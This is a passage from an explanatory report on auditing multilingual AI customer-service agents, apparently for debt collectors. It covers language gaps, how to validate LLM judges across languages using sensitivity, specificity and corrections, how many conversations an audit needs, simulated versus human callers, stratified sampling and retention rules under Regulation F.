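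One study looked at legal content, though not at compliance. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about matters such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English questions assumed American rules and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese questions assumed China's. Someone in Texas who asks in Mandarin how long she has to dispute a debt could therefore get a rule from the wrong country. A lender's agent should make this mistake less often if its instructions say that American law applies, but the study did not test such instructions. An auditor can easily add the debt question to the Mandarin scenarios.

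The missing study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could have native speakers localise tasks like those in *CXBench*, then report how often agents omit each required notice in each language.

### Are newer models closing the gap?

There is good evidence of progress in widely spoken languages. In *IndicFDB*, Roy, Banga and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial voice services in up to ten Indian languages and found them unexpectedly consistent. When a simulated user interrupted with a new question, replies from the Gemini and Grok services scored at least 4.79 out of 5 for relevance in every language each service covered. The best dictation system in *Beyond Word Error Rate* got only 3.1% of Hindi words wrong. In τ-Multilingual, Hindi calls went about as well as English ones.

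But consistency varied by supplier even in these tests. OpenAI's GPT Live scored 4.98 in English, 4.55 in Punjabi and 4.00 in Gujarati. Some of the other dictation systems failed on a fifth to a quarter of the Hindi clips. Roy and colleagues measured whether a reply was timely and relevant, so an agent could score well and still quote the wrong balance.

A newer model can also improve across languages without narrowing the gap between them. Kuang and colleagues tested two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. The newer one's task completion rate was about 5 percentage points higher in both high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap hardly changed. It kept to the customer's language more often than its predecessor in high-resource languages (94.5% against 89.0%) but less often in low-resource ones (81.7% against 84.9%). One pair of models is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that an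 upgrade can improve the service for some customers and worsen it for others.

The amount of training data explains only part of the pattern. Korean has far more of it than Ewe, yet agents working in Korean still failed about half or more of the identity lookups, largely because they put names in the wrong fields. A clearer instruction about names might fix this where better speech recognition might not. Agents working in Ewe or Bambara first need more recorded speech. A company choosing an agent for Korean customers therefore learns little from a general claim that models are getting better at languages.

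English results help somewhat with that choice. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, average success in English correlated strongly with average success in the five other languages (0.90 to 0.96). English results were much less predictive of whether an agent would succeed three times in a row, with correlations as low as 0.49 for Thai. All these correlations are based on only nine averages, from three models and three companies. A lender could reasonably use English scores to shortlist models, but it would need repeated calls in Thai to learn whether the agent treats Thai speakers reliably.

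## Whether the grader can be trusted in each language

The violation rates measured in an audit depend on the grader as well as the agent. In a large audit, the grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model that reads each conversation and marks every check as pass or fail. If the judge misses more violations in Vietnamese than in English, an agent that breaks the law twice as often in Vietnamese can look almost equally compliant in both languages.

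### Why audits use LLM judges

If a bilingual reviewer needs ten minutes to listen to a call and grade it, grading 1,000 calls in each of six languages would take 1,000 hours, or 2,000 with two reviewers per call. Few reviewers know both the law and a language such as Hmong. An LLM judge costs far less and can grade a new set of calls whenever the company changes its agent. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judging methods, reports that LLM judges come close to human quality on many open-ended tasks and that human graders often disagree with one another.

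Ordinary software can do some checks without a person or a judge, such as comparing an amount with the account record or counting calls. The judge handles questions of meaning, such as whether the customer disputed the debt, and needs the same evidence a person would. A judge that receives only the transcript cannot tell whether the agent recorded the dispute, although some of the newer judges in the survey can look up missing evidence before deciding.

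The auditor still needs bilingual reviewers, because their verdicts are the standard for measuring the judge. They also notice things that are missing from a transcript, such as a threatening tone in a polite phrase. But reviewers make mistakes. In the safety institutes' multilingual exercise, Vij and colleagues found that annotators occasionally changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, and there were few annotators in most languages to check each other's work.

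An auditor can reduce this problem by having two native speakers grade the same sample separately and a third settle their disagreements. The report should also state which dialect of Spanish or Arabic the reviewers speak. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that people may misjudge a text in an unfamiliar dialect.

### How a judge can hide a language gap

Two numbers describe a judge's errors on a pass-or-fail check. **Sensitivity** is the share of real violations the judge flags, and **specificity** is the share of compliant conversations it passes. Both can differ between languages.

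Suppose an auditor uses a grader to check 10,000 conversations in each of two languages, one of them Vietnamese. The grader has the same specificity in both languages but is much worse at spotting violations in Vietnamese.

| | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 400 (4%) | 800 (8%) |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Violations flagged | 360 | 480 |
| Violations missed | 40 | 320 |
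| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Compliant conversations flagged by mistake | 288 | 276 |
| All conversations flagged | 648 (6.5%) | 756 (7.6%) |

The true language gap is 4 percentage points, but the audit measures a gap of about 1 point. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.40 in Vietnamese, it would flag only 6.0% of the Vietnamese conversations, and Vietnamese speakers would appear to be treated better than English speakers.

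Companies often have people review only the conversations that software has flagged. Here, that would remove the false alarms but leave confirmed rates of 3.6% and 4.8%, because nobody would look for violations among the conversations the judge passed. If reviewers reread 300 of those conversations, chosen at random, they would find about ten violations in Vietnamese and one in English. That difference would show that something was wrong with the judge.

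#### Why agreement is not enough

Researchers often report how frequently a judge agrees with people. In the example, the judge agrees with the correct verdict 96.7% of the time in English and 94.0% in Vietnamese. The Vietnamese figure is only two percentage points above the 92% that a judge would score by passing every conversation and detecting no violations.

**Cohen's kappa** allows for agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

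κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two graders gave verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Vietnamese, *p*ₑ is 0.08 × 0.0756 + 0.92 × 0.9244, or about 0.856, and kappa is 0.58, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

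Kappa is 0.67 in English, fairly close to the Vietnamese value, even though the judge misses one violation in ten in English and four in ten in Vietnamese. An auditor who looked only at kappa could easily overlook this difference, so the report should give sensitivity and specificity for each language.

### Correcting the violation rate

An auditor who knows both error rates can work back to the true rate. Let θ be the true violation rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The judge flags a share *Se* of the violations and, by mistake, a share 1 − *Sp* of the compliant conversations. The observed rate *p* is therefore:

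*p* = θ × *Se* + (1 − θ) × (1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

*p* = θ × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For Vietnamese, this is (0.0756 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0456 / 0.57, which is 8%. For English it is 0.0348 / 0.87, which is 4%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about the judge as well as the sample. In the paper's simulations, these 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never did.

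The auditor estimates *Se* and *Sp* from a validation sample that native speakers have also graded. Random calls may contain too few violations, so the auditor can add staged calls in which the agent's side contains a known violation. The formula allows this because the share of violations in the validation sample need not match the share in the audit. But the staged violations have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because more blatant ones would make the estimated sensitivity too high and the corrected rate too low.

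The violations also shouldn't all come from conversations the judge has flagged, because its sensitivity on that sample would be 100% no matter how many violations it misses elsewhere.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is Youden's *J*. It is 0.87 for the English judge and 0.57 for the Vietnamese one. When *J* is zero, the judge flags compliant and unlawful conversations at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula is undefined. When it is just above zero, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

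Even with a fairly good judge, the corrected violation rate can be unreliable when violations are rare. If the Vietnamese specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the same 7.6% flag rate would give a corrected rate of 4.7%. At 0.99, the corrected rate would be 11.1%. The formula can also return a negative rate, as it would if the judge flagged 2% of conversations and had an estimated specificity of 0.97. The cause would probably be chance or a wrong estimate of specificity.

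Sensitivity is hard to estimate precisely for the same reason. Suppose the validation sample contains 20 Vietnamese violations and the judge catches 12. The estimated sensitivity is 0.60, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. The corrected violation rate would be about 13% at the low end of that interval and 6% at the high end, even if the auditor knew everything else exactly.

#### Borrowing the English error rates

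Validating the judge only in English can leave its errors in other languages undetected. In the example, the Vietnamese violation rate would come out as 5.2% instead of 8%, which would hide most of the gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with shared error rates can badly distort a comparison. One of his tests compared two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. Fiedler compared models rather than languages, but the same algebra applies to both.

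He recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* separately for each group, along with the difference in *J* and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing error rates between groups. Sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals included zero but the shared correction produced a false difference of 6 to 9 points.

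A method called PPI++ held up better in Fiedler's tests. It starts from the violation rate that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it slightly if the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was unusual:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people find violations in 9% of 400 random Vietnamese calls. The judge flags 8.25% of those calls but 7.56% of all the calls, so the sample probably has a slightly higher rate of violations than the full set. With this judge, the best λ is about 0.6, and the estimate falls to 8.6%. With a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay at about the human figure of 9%. In the biology test, PPI++ identified the better model but still overstated its lead. PPI++ also needs a random sample, so the auditor has to leave out the staged violations.

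### What is known about judges in other languages

Published research offers little help in choosing a judge for a particular language. *Challenges and Recommendations* searched the main archive of research on language processing and found 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference verdicts in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for conversations in five languages but checked it against human judgments only in English. Eight papers did not check the judge at all, including three that graded text in low-resource languages.

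The review also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 graded text in nine languages. When human opinions differed, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. An audit judge with the same tendency would miss violations in those languages.

#### The kappa of 0.3

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models questions and answers, summaries and other texts that matched across a total of 25 languages. They reported an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, a discouraging figure that several later papers cite. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two graders. The individual results in the paper average lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

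Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate grader, so their kappa measures whether one model gives the same verdict in every language, not whether it agrees with native speakers. Every answer in their tests was correct, and when nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be very low even if the judge is consistent. GPT-3.5, for instance, accepted 97.7% of the answers on a reading test but had a kappa of 0.14. With so few rejections, its verdicts in two languages must have matched at least 95% of the time on average.

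The more worrying result is that GPT-4o rejected 8% of the correct answers on the reading test, 15% in mathematics and 34% in summarization. In an audit, these rejections would be false alarms. The study cannot show how often the models would have missed a violation, because it gave them no wrong answers to grade.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured consistency and accuracy on six sets of questions. Its basic judge was most consistent (kappa 0.55) on a set where it was right only 56% of the time. On the set where it was most accurate, at 74%, kappa was 0.24.

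*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) included wrong answers in its test, which asked four judges to choose the better of two responses in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. All four were most accurate in English, by 2 to 6 points, and 11% to 14% of their verdicts changed with the language. When comparing an English answer with its Chinese translation, they usually called it a tie and otherwise chose the Chinese more often, so they did not favour English text as such. A language model made the translations, so translation errors may explain some of the changed verdicts.

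#### The judge matters more than the prompt

A company whose judge performs badly in Swahili might first try rewriting the judge's instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested nine ways of instructing four judges in 27 languages and collected more than a million scores. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, while the style of instruction explained 1.2%. Another 5.6% depended on which instructions were paired with which judge, so instructions that helped one judge could harm another.

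Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 on a five-point scale but lowered the average from Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by more than 2 points on the same texts. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, which may explain part of the drop. Most of the texts were good human writing, so this experiment too gives better evidence about false alarms than about missed violations.

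Mehrabi and colleagues used openly available models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, and Yin used mostly small, cheap ones. The strongest models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes, but an auditor still has to measure how many they make.

#### Agreement with native speakers

Studies that compare judges with native speakers are more encouraging for some languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) had its judge decide whether each answer was safe, and kappa was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) gave its judge four categories, including "ambiguous". Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the verdicts in South Asian languages, and the average kappa was 0.63. Agreement may have been lower because four categories are harder to judge than pass or fail, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

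Judges agree with people less often in some languages than in others. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell that a model had refused to write misinformation. The judges typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but did notably worse in Igbo. The amount of text available in a language isn't a safe guide to agreement, however. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the largest gaps between the judge and human experts in Vij and colleagues' exercise were in Japanese and Telugu, even though Japanese has far more text than Telugu.

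### Grading the original or a translation

An auditor could translate every conversation into English and use one judge that has passed its tests in English. A lawyer who speaks only English could then read the same text that the judge grades.

Once a conversation is translated into English, the judge cannot check whether the agent gave the required disclosure in Spanish. Translation can also hide a violation, such as the false threat of a lawsuit in *demanda final*. In Vietnamese, a customer's *dạ* may only be a polite sign that she is listening, but translated as "yes," it could look like agreement to a payment.

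The evidence on translated grading is limited. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a judge's scores for original answers with its scores for their English translations. The scores differed little in languages with a moderate or large amount of text, but in Zulu the translations received more extreme scores. The comparison doesn't show which scores were right.

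Mehrabi and colleagues did compare the judge's scores with human ones, for machine translations into African languages. When they told the judge to translate the text into English in its reply and then grade it, the correlation with human scores was 0.24 to 0.33, compared with 0.37 to 0.42 when they told it to act as a professional translator. But part of the task was to judge how natural the text sounded, which is hard to do from an English version. Translation may do less harm when the judge is checking whether the agent stated the right balance.

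A reasonable compromise is to write the instructions in English and give the judge the conversation in its original language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) did this so that the quality of translated instructions could not affect the results. The auditor can still give the lawyer a translation, and send the case to a bilingual reviewer whenever the verdicts on the original and the translation differ.

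Another easy test is to run the judge twice, once with its instructions in each language, and count how many verdicts change. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* reports a similar test of automated safety filters, using the same policy in English and Farsi. The human reviewer graded each answer only once, because a fluent speaker of both languages has no reason to change a verdict when the policy is translated. If the judge's verdicts often change, its instructions or its ability in one of the languages needs improvement.

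### Deciding whether a judge is good enough

No statute or regulator's rule sets a minimum accuracy for an LLM judge. The auditor therefore has to choose one, preferably before seeing any results, and apply it separately to each language and each important check. An audit could adopt rules like these:

- Two native speakers grade the validation sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.
- The sample contains at least 60 violations and 200 compliant conversations in each language.
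- The judge catches at least 90% of the violations and passes at least 97% of the compliant conversations.
- Its kappa with the reviewers is no more than 0.1 below the reviewers' kappa with each other.
- The auditor repeats the validation after any change to the judge or its instructions, and after major changes to the agent.

The numbers are only examples, and a sample of this size leaves considerable doubt. A judge that catches 54 of 60 violations has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 95%. Smaller samples generally give wider intervals. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), people agreed with the judges on 33 of 40 messages, or 82.5%, with an interval from 70% to 92.5%.

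Reviewers who can see the judge's verdict may be inclined to accept it. In the safety institutes' later exercise with agents, Seah and colleagues let human annotators consult the verdicts of two LLM judges, so the published disagreement rates may be too low.

The comparison with human agreement matters because some checks are hard for everyone. If two native speakers often disagree about the overall impression of a call, the check itself may be at fault, in which case a different judge won't help. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) made this kind of comparison for translation quality. Its judge's scores correlated with those of native speakers at 0.86 or more in French and Indonesian and 0.73 or more in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Two people's scores on that scale usually correlate at about 0.48.

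The auditor should also consider using a judge from a different developer than the agent's model. Vij and colleagues did this because models may favour text from their own family. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* found no such favouritism in its judges, so the precaution may not always be necessary, but it takes little effort.

### Where no judge passes

If a judge fails in one language, trying another model is more promising than repeatedly rewording the instructions. A majority vote among several judges may also help. Fu and Liu combined three open models and found that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the majority vote was more consistent across languages than the least consistent model on four of five tasks, but more consistent than the most consistent model on only two. A vote is therefore mainly useful to an auditor who doesn't know which judge is best.

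When every judge fails, bilingual reviewers should grade a random sample themselves. Their grades may give a better estimate even when a judge is fairly good. At a true violation rate of 8%, under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 94% on both before its corrected estimate beats human grading alone. At a rate of 4%, it needs about 97%. Both figures assume that reviewers grade the same number of randomly chosen calls either way. In the Vietnamese example, the corrected estimate would have nearly twice the variance of the estimate from human grading alone.

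A judge that is too unreliable to measure the violation rate can still help reviewers find violations. If it flags 200 Vietnamese calls and native speakers confirm that the agent misstated the debt in 70 of them, the company has 70 customers to contact and a fault to repair. The auditor can report at least 70 violations but cannot compare that number with the English count.

For some languages, the auditor may find neither a reliable grader nor enough qualified reviewers. The report should then list the language as untested, because English results are weak evidence of how the agent behaves in it. Meanwhile, the company could send customers who speak that language to a human interpreter rather than an agent whose conversations nobody can check.

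## How many conversations an audit needs

To be 95% confident that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of its conversations, an auditor needs 299 conversations with no violations. Each language needs its own 299, so an audit of twelve languages needs 3,588. To check how the agent handles disputes, the customer must dispute a debt in all 299 conversations.

### What a clean sample proves

If an agent breaks a rule in a share *p* of its conversations, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor needs enough conversations to bring that chance down to 5%:

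*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 1%, this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299. The same formula is in *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks. The OCC still listed it on its website in summer 2026. The table uses the booklet's figures for 95% confidence.

| Rate to rule out | Clean conversations, one language | Clean conversations, twelve languages | Upper limit if one conversation fails |
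|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 348 | 15.3% |
| 7% | 42 | 504 | 10.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 708 | 7.8% |
| 3% | 99 | 1,188 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 3,588 | 1.6% |

Finding no violations in 40 conversations rules out only violation rates above about 7.2%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three, a shortcut from medical research, puts the upper limit at 3/*n*, or 7.5% for 40 conversations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials with no recorded harm, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. The same question applies to an audit, because the formula assumes the grader catches every violation. To rule out a violation rate of 1%, an auditor would need 299 conversations without a flag from a perfect grader, or 498 if the grader misses four violations in ten.

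A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 clean conversations is only 22%. An auditor who expects an occasional failure can plan from the start for 473 conversations with at most one violation, which also rules out a rate of 1%. But the auditor can't add conversations after a failure until the result looks acceptable. The OCC tells examiners to set the rate and confidence level before they select a sample, and to draw a new sample if they decide to test more.

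The OCC uses the term "tolerance rate" for the violation rate that an audit is meant to rule out, but the law doesn't allow violations up to that rate. A single false threat of arrest can be illegal, no matter how many other calls are lawful.

Auditing twelve languages also raises the chance of a misleading result. If the true rate were exactly 1% in all twelve, there would be a 46% chance that at least one language had a clean sample.

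#### Rare but serious violations

Ruling out a violation rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 conversations without a violation per language, and ruling out 0.01% takes almost 30,000. Some violations, such as telling a stranger about a customer's debt, are serious enough to matter at those rates.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that running more ordinary prompts is an inefficient way to look for rare harm. A better method is a test that an unsafe system would probably fail and a safe one would probably pass. In one of her illustrations, the unsafe system fails the test 90% of the time and the safe one 10%, so a single pass is nine times as likely from the safe system. If ordinary prompts made the unsafe system fail once in 1,000 tries and the safe one half as often, about 4,400 clean results would be needed to provide as much evidence.

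For a debt collector, such a test could have the customer's brother answer the phone and ask, in Vietnamese, what the call is about. An auditor learns more about how the agent handles private information from 30 of these calls than from 300 that the customer answers herself. But the 30 calls don't show how often the violation happens in practice, because a brother answers only some real calls.

### Comparing two languages

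It takes more conversations to show that two languages differ than to show that one has a low violation rate. Suppose the true rates are 4% in Vietnamese and 2% in English. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about this many conversations in each language:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The audit needs about 1,140 conversations per language (7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004), or about 13,700 for twelve languages. The software in *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation.

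With only 299 conversations per language, the auditor would detect this gap about 30% of the time. "We found no significant difference" is therefore a weak defence for a company that ran a test of that size. Paired tests can reduce the number of conversations needed if the same scenarios tend to be hard in both languages.

### Conversations that fail together

These formulas treat every conversation as independent evidence, but many failures can have one cause. Suppose a faulty prompt makes the agent skip half the disclosure whenever a customer has two debts. If 30 of the auditor's 300 Vietnamese scenarios involve two debts, the agent may fail all 30. The measured violation rate would be 10%, but that figure mostly reflects how many such scenarios the auditor chose to write. If 1% of Vietnamese-speaking customers have two debts, the real rate is probably closer to 1%.

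The same fault could also go unnoticed if none of the 300 scenarios involves two debts. The sample may then contain no failures, and the auditor can't use a formula to work out what it left out. The OCC tells examiners to look for a common root cause behind the exceptions they find. An audit report should likewise give the number of separate faults as well as failed conversations.

#### Repeating the same scenarios

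An auditor could also reach 300 conversations by running 30 scenarios ten times each. These are worth less than 300 different scenarios because an agent that passes a scenario once will probably pass it again. If each scenario runs *T* times and the correlation between runs is ρ, the number of independent conversations that would give the same precision is roughly:

*n* / [1 + (*T* − 1)ρ]

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on a general test of AI agents. At those values, the 300 conversations provide only as much information as about 38 to 80 independent ones, and finding no violations rules out only violation rates above roughly 4% to 8%. The correlation for legal violations may be different.

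With a fixed budget, adding scenarios is better than adding repeats. In one example from Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 tasks 4 times each gave a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Repeats are still useful after a failure for finding out whether the agent always makes that mistake or only sometimes.

#### Translated copies

Answers to translations of the same scenario are also not independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a test of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 1.88 times as large as it would have been if all 2,500 questions were treated as independent. The 2,500 answers were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones.

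If an auditor translates 299 different scenarios into twelve languages, the separate claim about each language is still valid, because no scenario repeats within a language. But the combined 3,588 conversations give a less precise estimate of the agent's overall violation rate than 3,588 different scenarios would.

When a sample contains some violations, the auditor can allow for these links by resampling. Software draws scenarios at random, with replacement, and calculates the violation rate across all their conversations. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the results gives the confidence interval. This doesn't work for a sample with no violations, because every redraw will have none either. A cautious auditor would then use the number of different scenarios as *n*.

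### When the agent changes

A sample's results apply only to the version of the agent that produced it. If the company changes the model, the instructions or the speech software, the old results don't cover the new version. The OCC says that sample results apply only to the period from which examiners drew the sample. In one of its examples, examiners use only the last six months of loans because the bank changed its policies six months earlier.

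Suppose an auditor has 299 clean calls, 200 from before an update and 99 from after it. For the agent now in use, those 99 calls rule out only violation rates above 3%. Even a change to the English instructions can affect Vietnamese calls, so the auditor can't safely retest English alone.

Rerunning every scenario that the agent once failed is an easy first step after an update. It shows whether old faults have returned but can't rule out new ones. To make a full audit worthwhile, the company should keep one version of the agent in place while the audit runs and store the version number with every conversation.

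### Where to find conversations in a rarely used language

A company may have 100,000 calls a year in English but only 200 in Vietnamese. The auditor can review recordings of those 200, have software simulate callers, or ask people to pose as customers. Each source is biased in a different way.

| | Recorded calls | Simulated callers | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is talking | Real customers | A language model | Native speakers with a script |
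| Main bias | Leaves out people who gave up or whom the company filed under the wrong language | Callers are usually too polite, clear and patient | Testers know the script and have no debt to worry about |
| Main limit | Few calls, and few examples of each problem | Little evidence of realism outside English | Cost, and the need for test accounts |
| Best use | Finding out what happened to customers | Testing many situations many times | Checking whether simulated results hold with people |

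#### Recorded calls

Recordings are the only direct evidence of how the company treated its customers. If the company has 200 recorded calls in Vietnamese, the auditor should review all of them, as the OCC advises when a population is smaller than the required sample. The result is an exact count for those calls, apart from grading errors.

But the recordings may be incomplete. New York City's code, in the version from American Legal Publishing, lets debt collection agencies record either all conversations or a random sample of at least 5% of calls. An agency that records 5% would have recordings of about ten of the 200 Vietnamese calls. If none of the ten contained a violation, the auditor could rule out only violation rates above 26%.

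The callers who fared worst may also be missing from the sample. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP, 2023) warned that overall figures on volume, waiting times and abandoned calls can hide problems at Medicaid call centres. Advocates had reported dropped calls and missing interpreters for people with limited English. An auditor should therefore include calls that ended in the first few seconds, and search the English files for callers who were speaking Vietnamese.

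#### Simulated callers

Simulation can supply 299 disputes in Vietnamese within a day, but it can't show that real customers would get the same result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same 165 customer service tasks with one agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages much more often than simulators and were less polite. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake.

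The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They also compared simulated results with those of real people at each level of difficulty and found an average mismatch of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American English.

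Both studies used English. If simulators represent some English speakers better than others, auditors have little reason to trust them in Vietnamese without a check. An auditor should also confirm that the simulated customer followed the scenario, which *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores separately from the agent's performance. Following the scenario perfectly does not guarantee that a simulator sounds like a real person.

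Simulating more calls doesn't remove these biases. Ten thousand clean calls from patient, articulate customers give a very precise estimate of how the agent treats such customers, but that estimate may not hold for others.

#### Human testers

The US government's Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) already uses human testers to monitor the call centres of private Medicare plans. In 2022, the test languages were English, Spanish, Cantonese, Mandarin, Vietnamese, French and Tagalog. Testers check whether an interpreter is available and whether the information is accurate. The programme still runs every year, according to the interpreting company LanguageLine.

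Human callers can hear a threatening tone and respond naturally, but their scripts are often narrow. Another interpreting company, Certified Languages, says each Medicare test caller asks three questions from a list of 18 to 20. A plan that prepares for those questions may do worse on others. The standard was also lenient for a legal duty. In guidance from 2019, HHS, the federal health department, set the threshold for action at an interpreter availability score below 75%.

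Medicare's testers call as prospective members, so they don't need an account. A debt collector's agent looks for the caller's account, so the company has to create realistic test accounts and keep the false debts from reaching a credit bureau. At 12 minutes each, 299 calls would also take about 60 hours per language, not including grading.

Zhou and colleagues recommend broad testing with simulators, followed by a smaller set of tasks with people. For Vietnamese, an auditor could review every recording, simulate 299 scenarios and have native speakers repeat 30 of them. If the 30 human calls contained no violations, the auditor could rule out only violation rates above 9.5%, but large differences from the simulated results would show that the simulator needs to be improved. The auditor should report the three results separately, because a total of 299 made up of recorded, simulated and human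 calls would not be a sample of any real group of customers.

### Why pooling hides a small language

Suppose an agent handles 90,000 English calls, 9,000 Spanish calls and 1,000 Vietnamese calls in a year. It breaks a rule in 20% of the Vietnamese calls and never in the others, so the overall violation rate is 0.2%. A random sample of 299 calls would contain about three in Vietnamese and would have a 55% chance of containing no violations. The auditor could then correctly report that the overall rate is below 1%, even though one Vietnamese speaker in five receives unlawful treatment.

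**Stratified sampling** avoids this by dividing calls into groups and sampling each one separately. The OCC tells examiners to treat a group as its own population if they want a conclusion about that group. In one of its examples, examiners sample 31 loans from three sales channels and find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. They can't calculate an upper limit for that channel from the combined sample, but they can draw a new sample from the channel alone.

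If the auditor takes 299 calls from each language, Vietnamese makes up a third of the sample but only 1% of the company's calls. The overall rate therefore has to give each language its real share. If the agent failed 3 English calls, 9 Spanish calls and 60 Vietnamese calls, the raw rate would be 8.0% (72 of 897). The weighted rate is:

0.90 × 1.0% + 0.09 × 3.0% + 0.01 × 20.1% ≈ 1.4%

The report needs both the weighted rate and the three separate ones, because the weighted rate alone would hide the Vietnamese problem again.

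**Risk-based sampling** concentrates on calls that are more likely to contain a violation or could do more harm. An auditor might choose calls in which the customer disputed the debt, the language changed or the agent fell silent. If the auditor picks these calls by judgement, the OCC allows examiners to report what they found but not to estimate a rate for the whole population. For example, an auditor who finds violations in five of 24 such calls can report that count, but can't conclude that 21% of all calls contain violations.

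Random selection within each risk group avoids that restriction. An auditor could take half of the disputed calls and 2% of the rest, then weight the results by each group's real size. This finds more violations than a simple random sample and still allows an estimate of the overall rate.

### How long the records last

An auditor can sample only what the company has kept. Section 1006.100 of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation F requires debt collectors to keep records that are evidence of compliance or noncompliance from the start of collection until three years after the last collection activity on the debt. The official commentary lists call logs and copies of documents sent to consumers as examples of such records.

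Regulation F doesn't require a debt collector to record calls, but one that does must keep each recording for three years after the call. It can therefore delete a recording long before it can delete the other records of the same debt. If the agent first called a customer in January 2027 and collection continued until June 2029, the company could delete the recording of that call in January 2030 but would have to keep the call log until June 2032.

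The regulation doesn't mention transcripts or AI instructions. Under the commentary, the duty covers any record of a type that could show compliance or noncompliance, so a stored transcript of a collection call very probably qualifies. It is less clear whether the duty covers old versions of the agent's instructions, although they could show why the agent left out a disclosure. Storing them is cheap, and without them an auditor may not know which calls came from the same agent.

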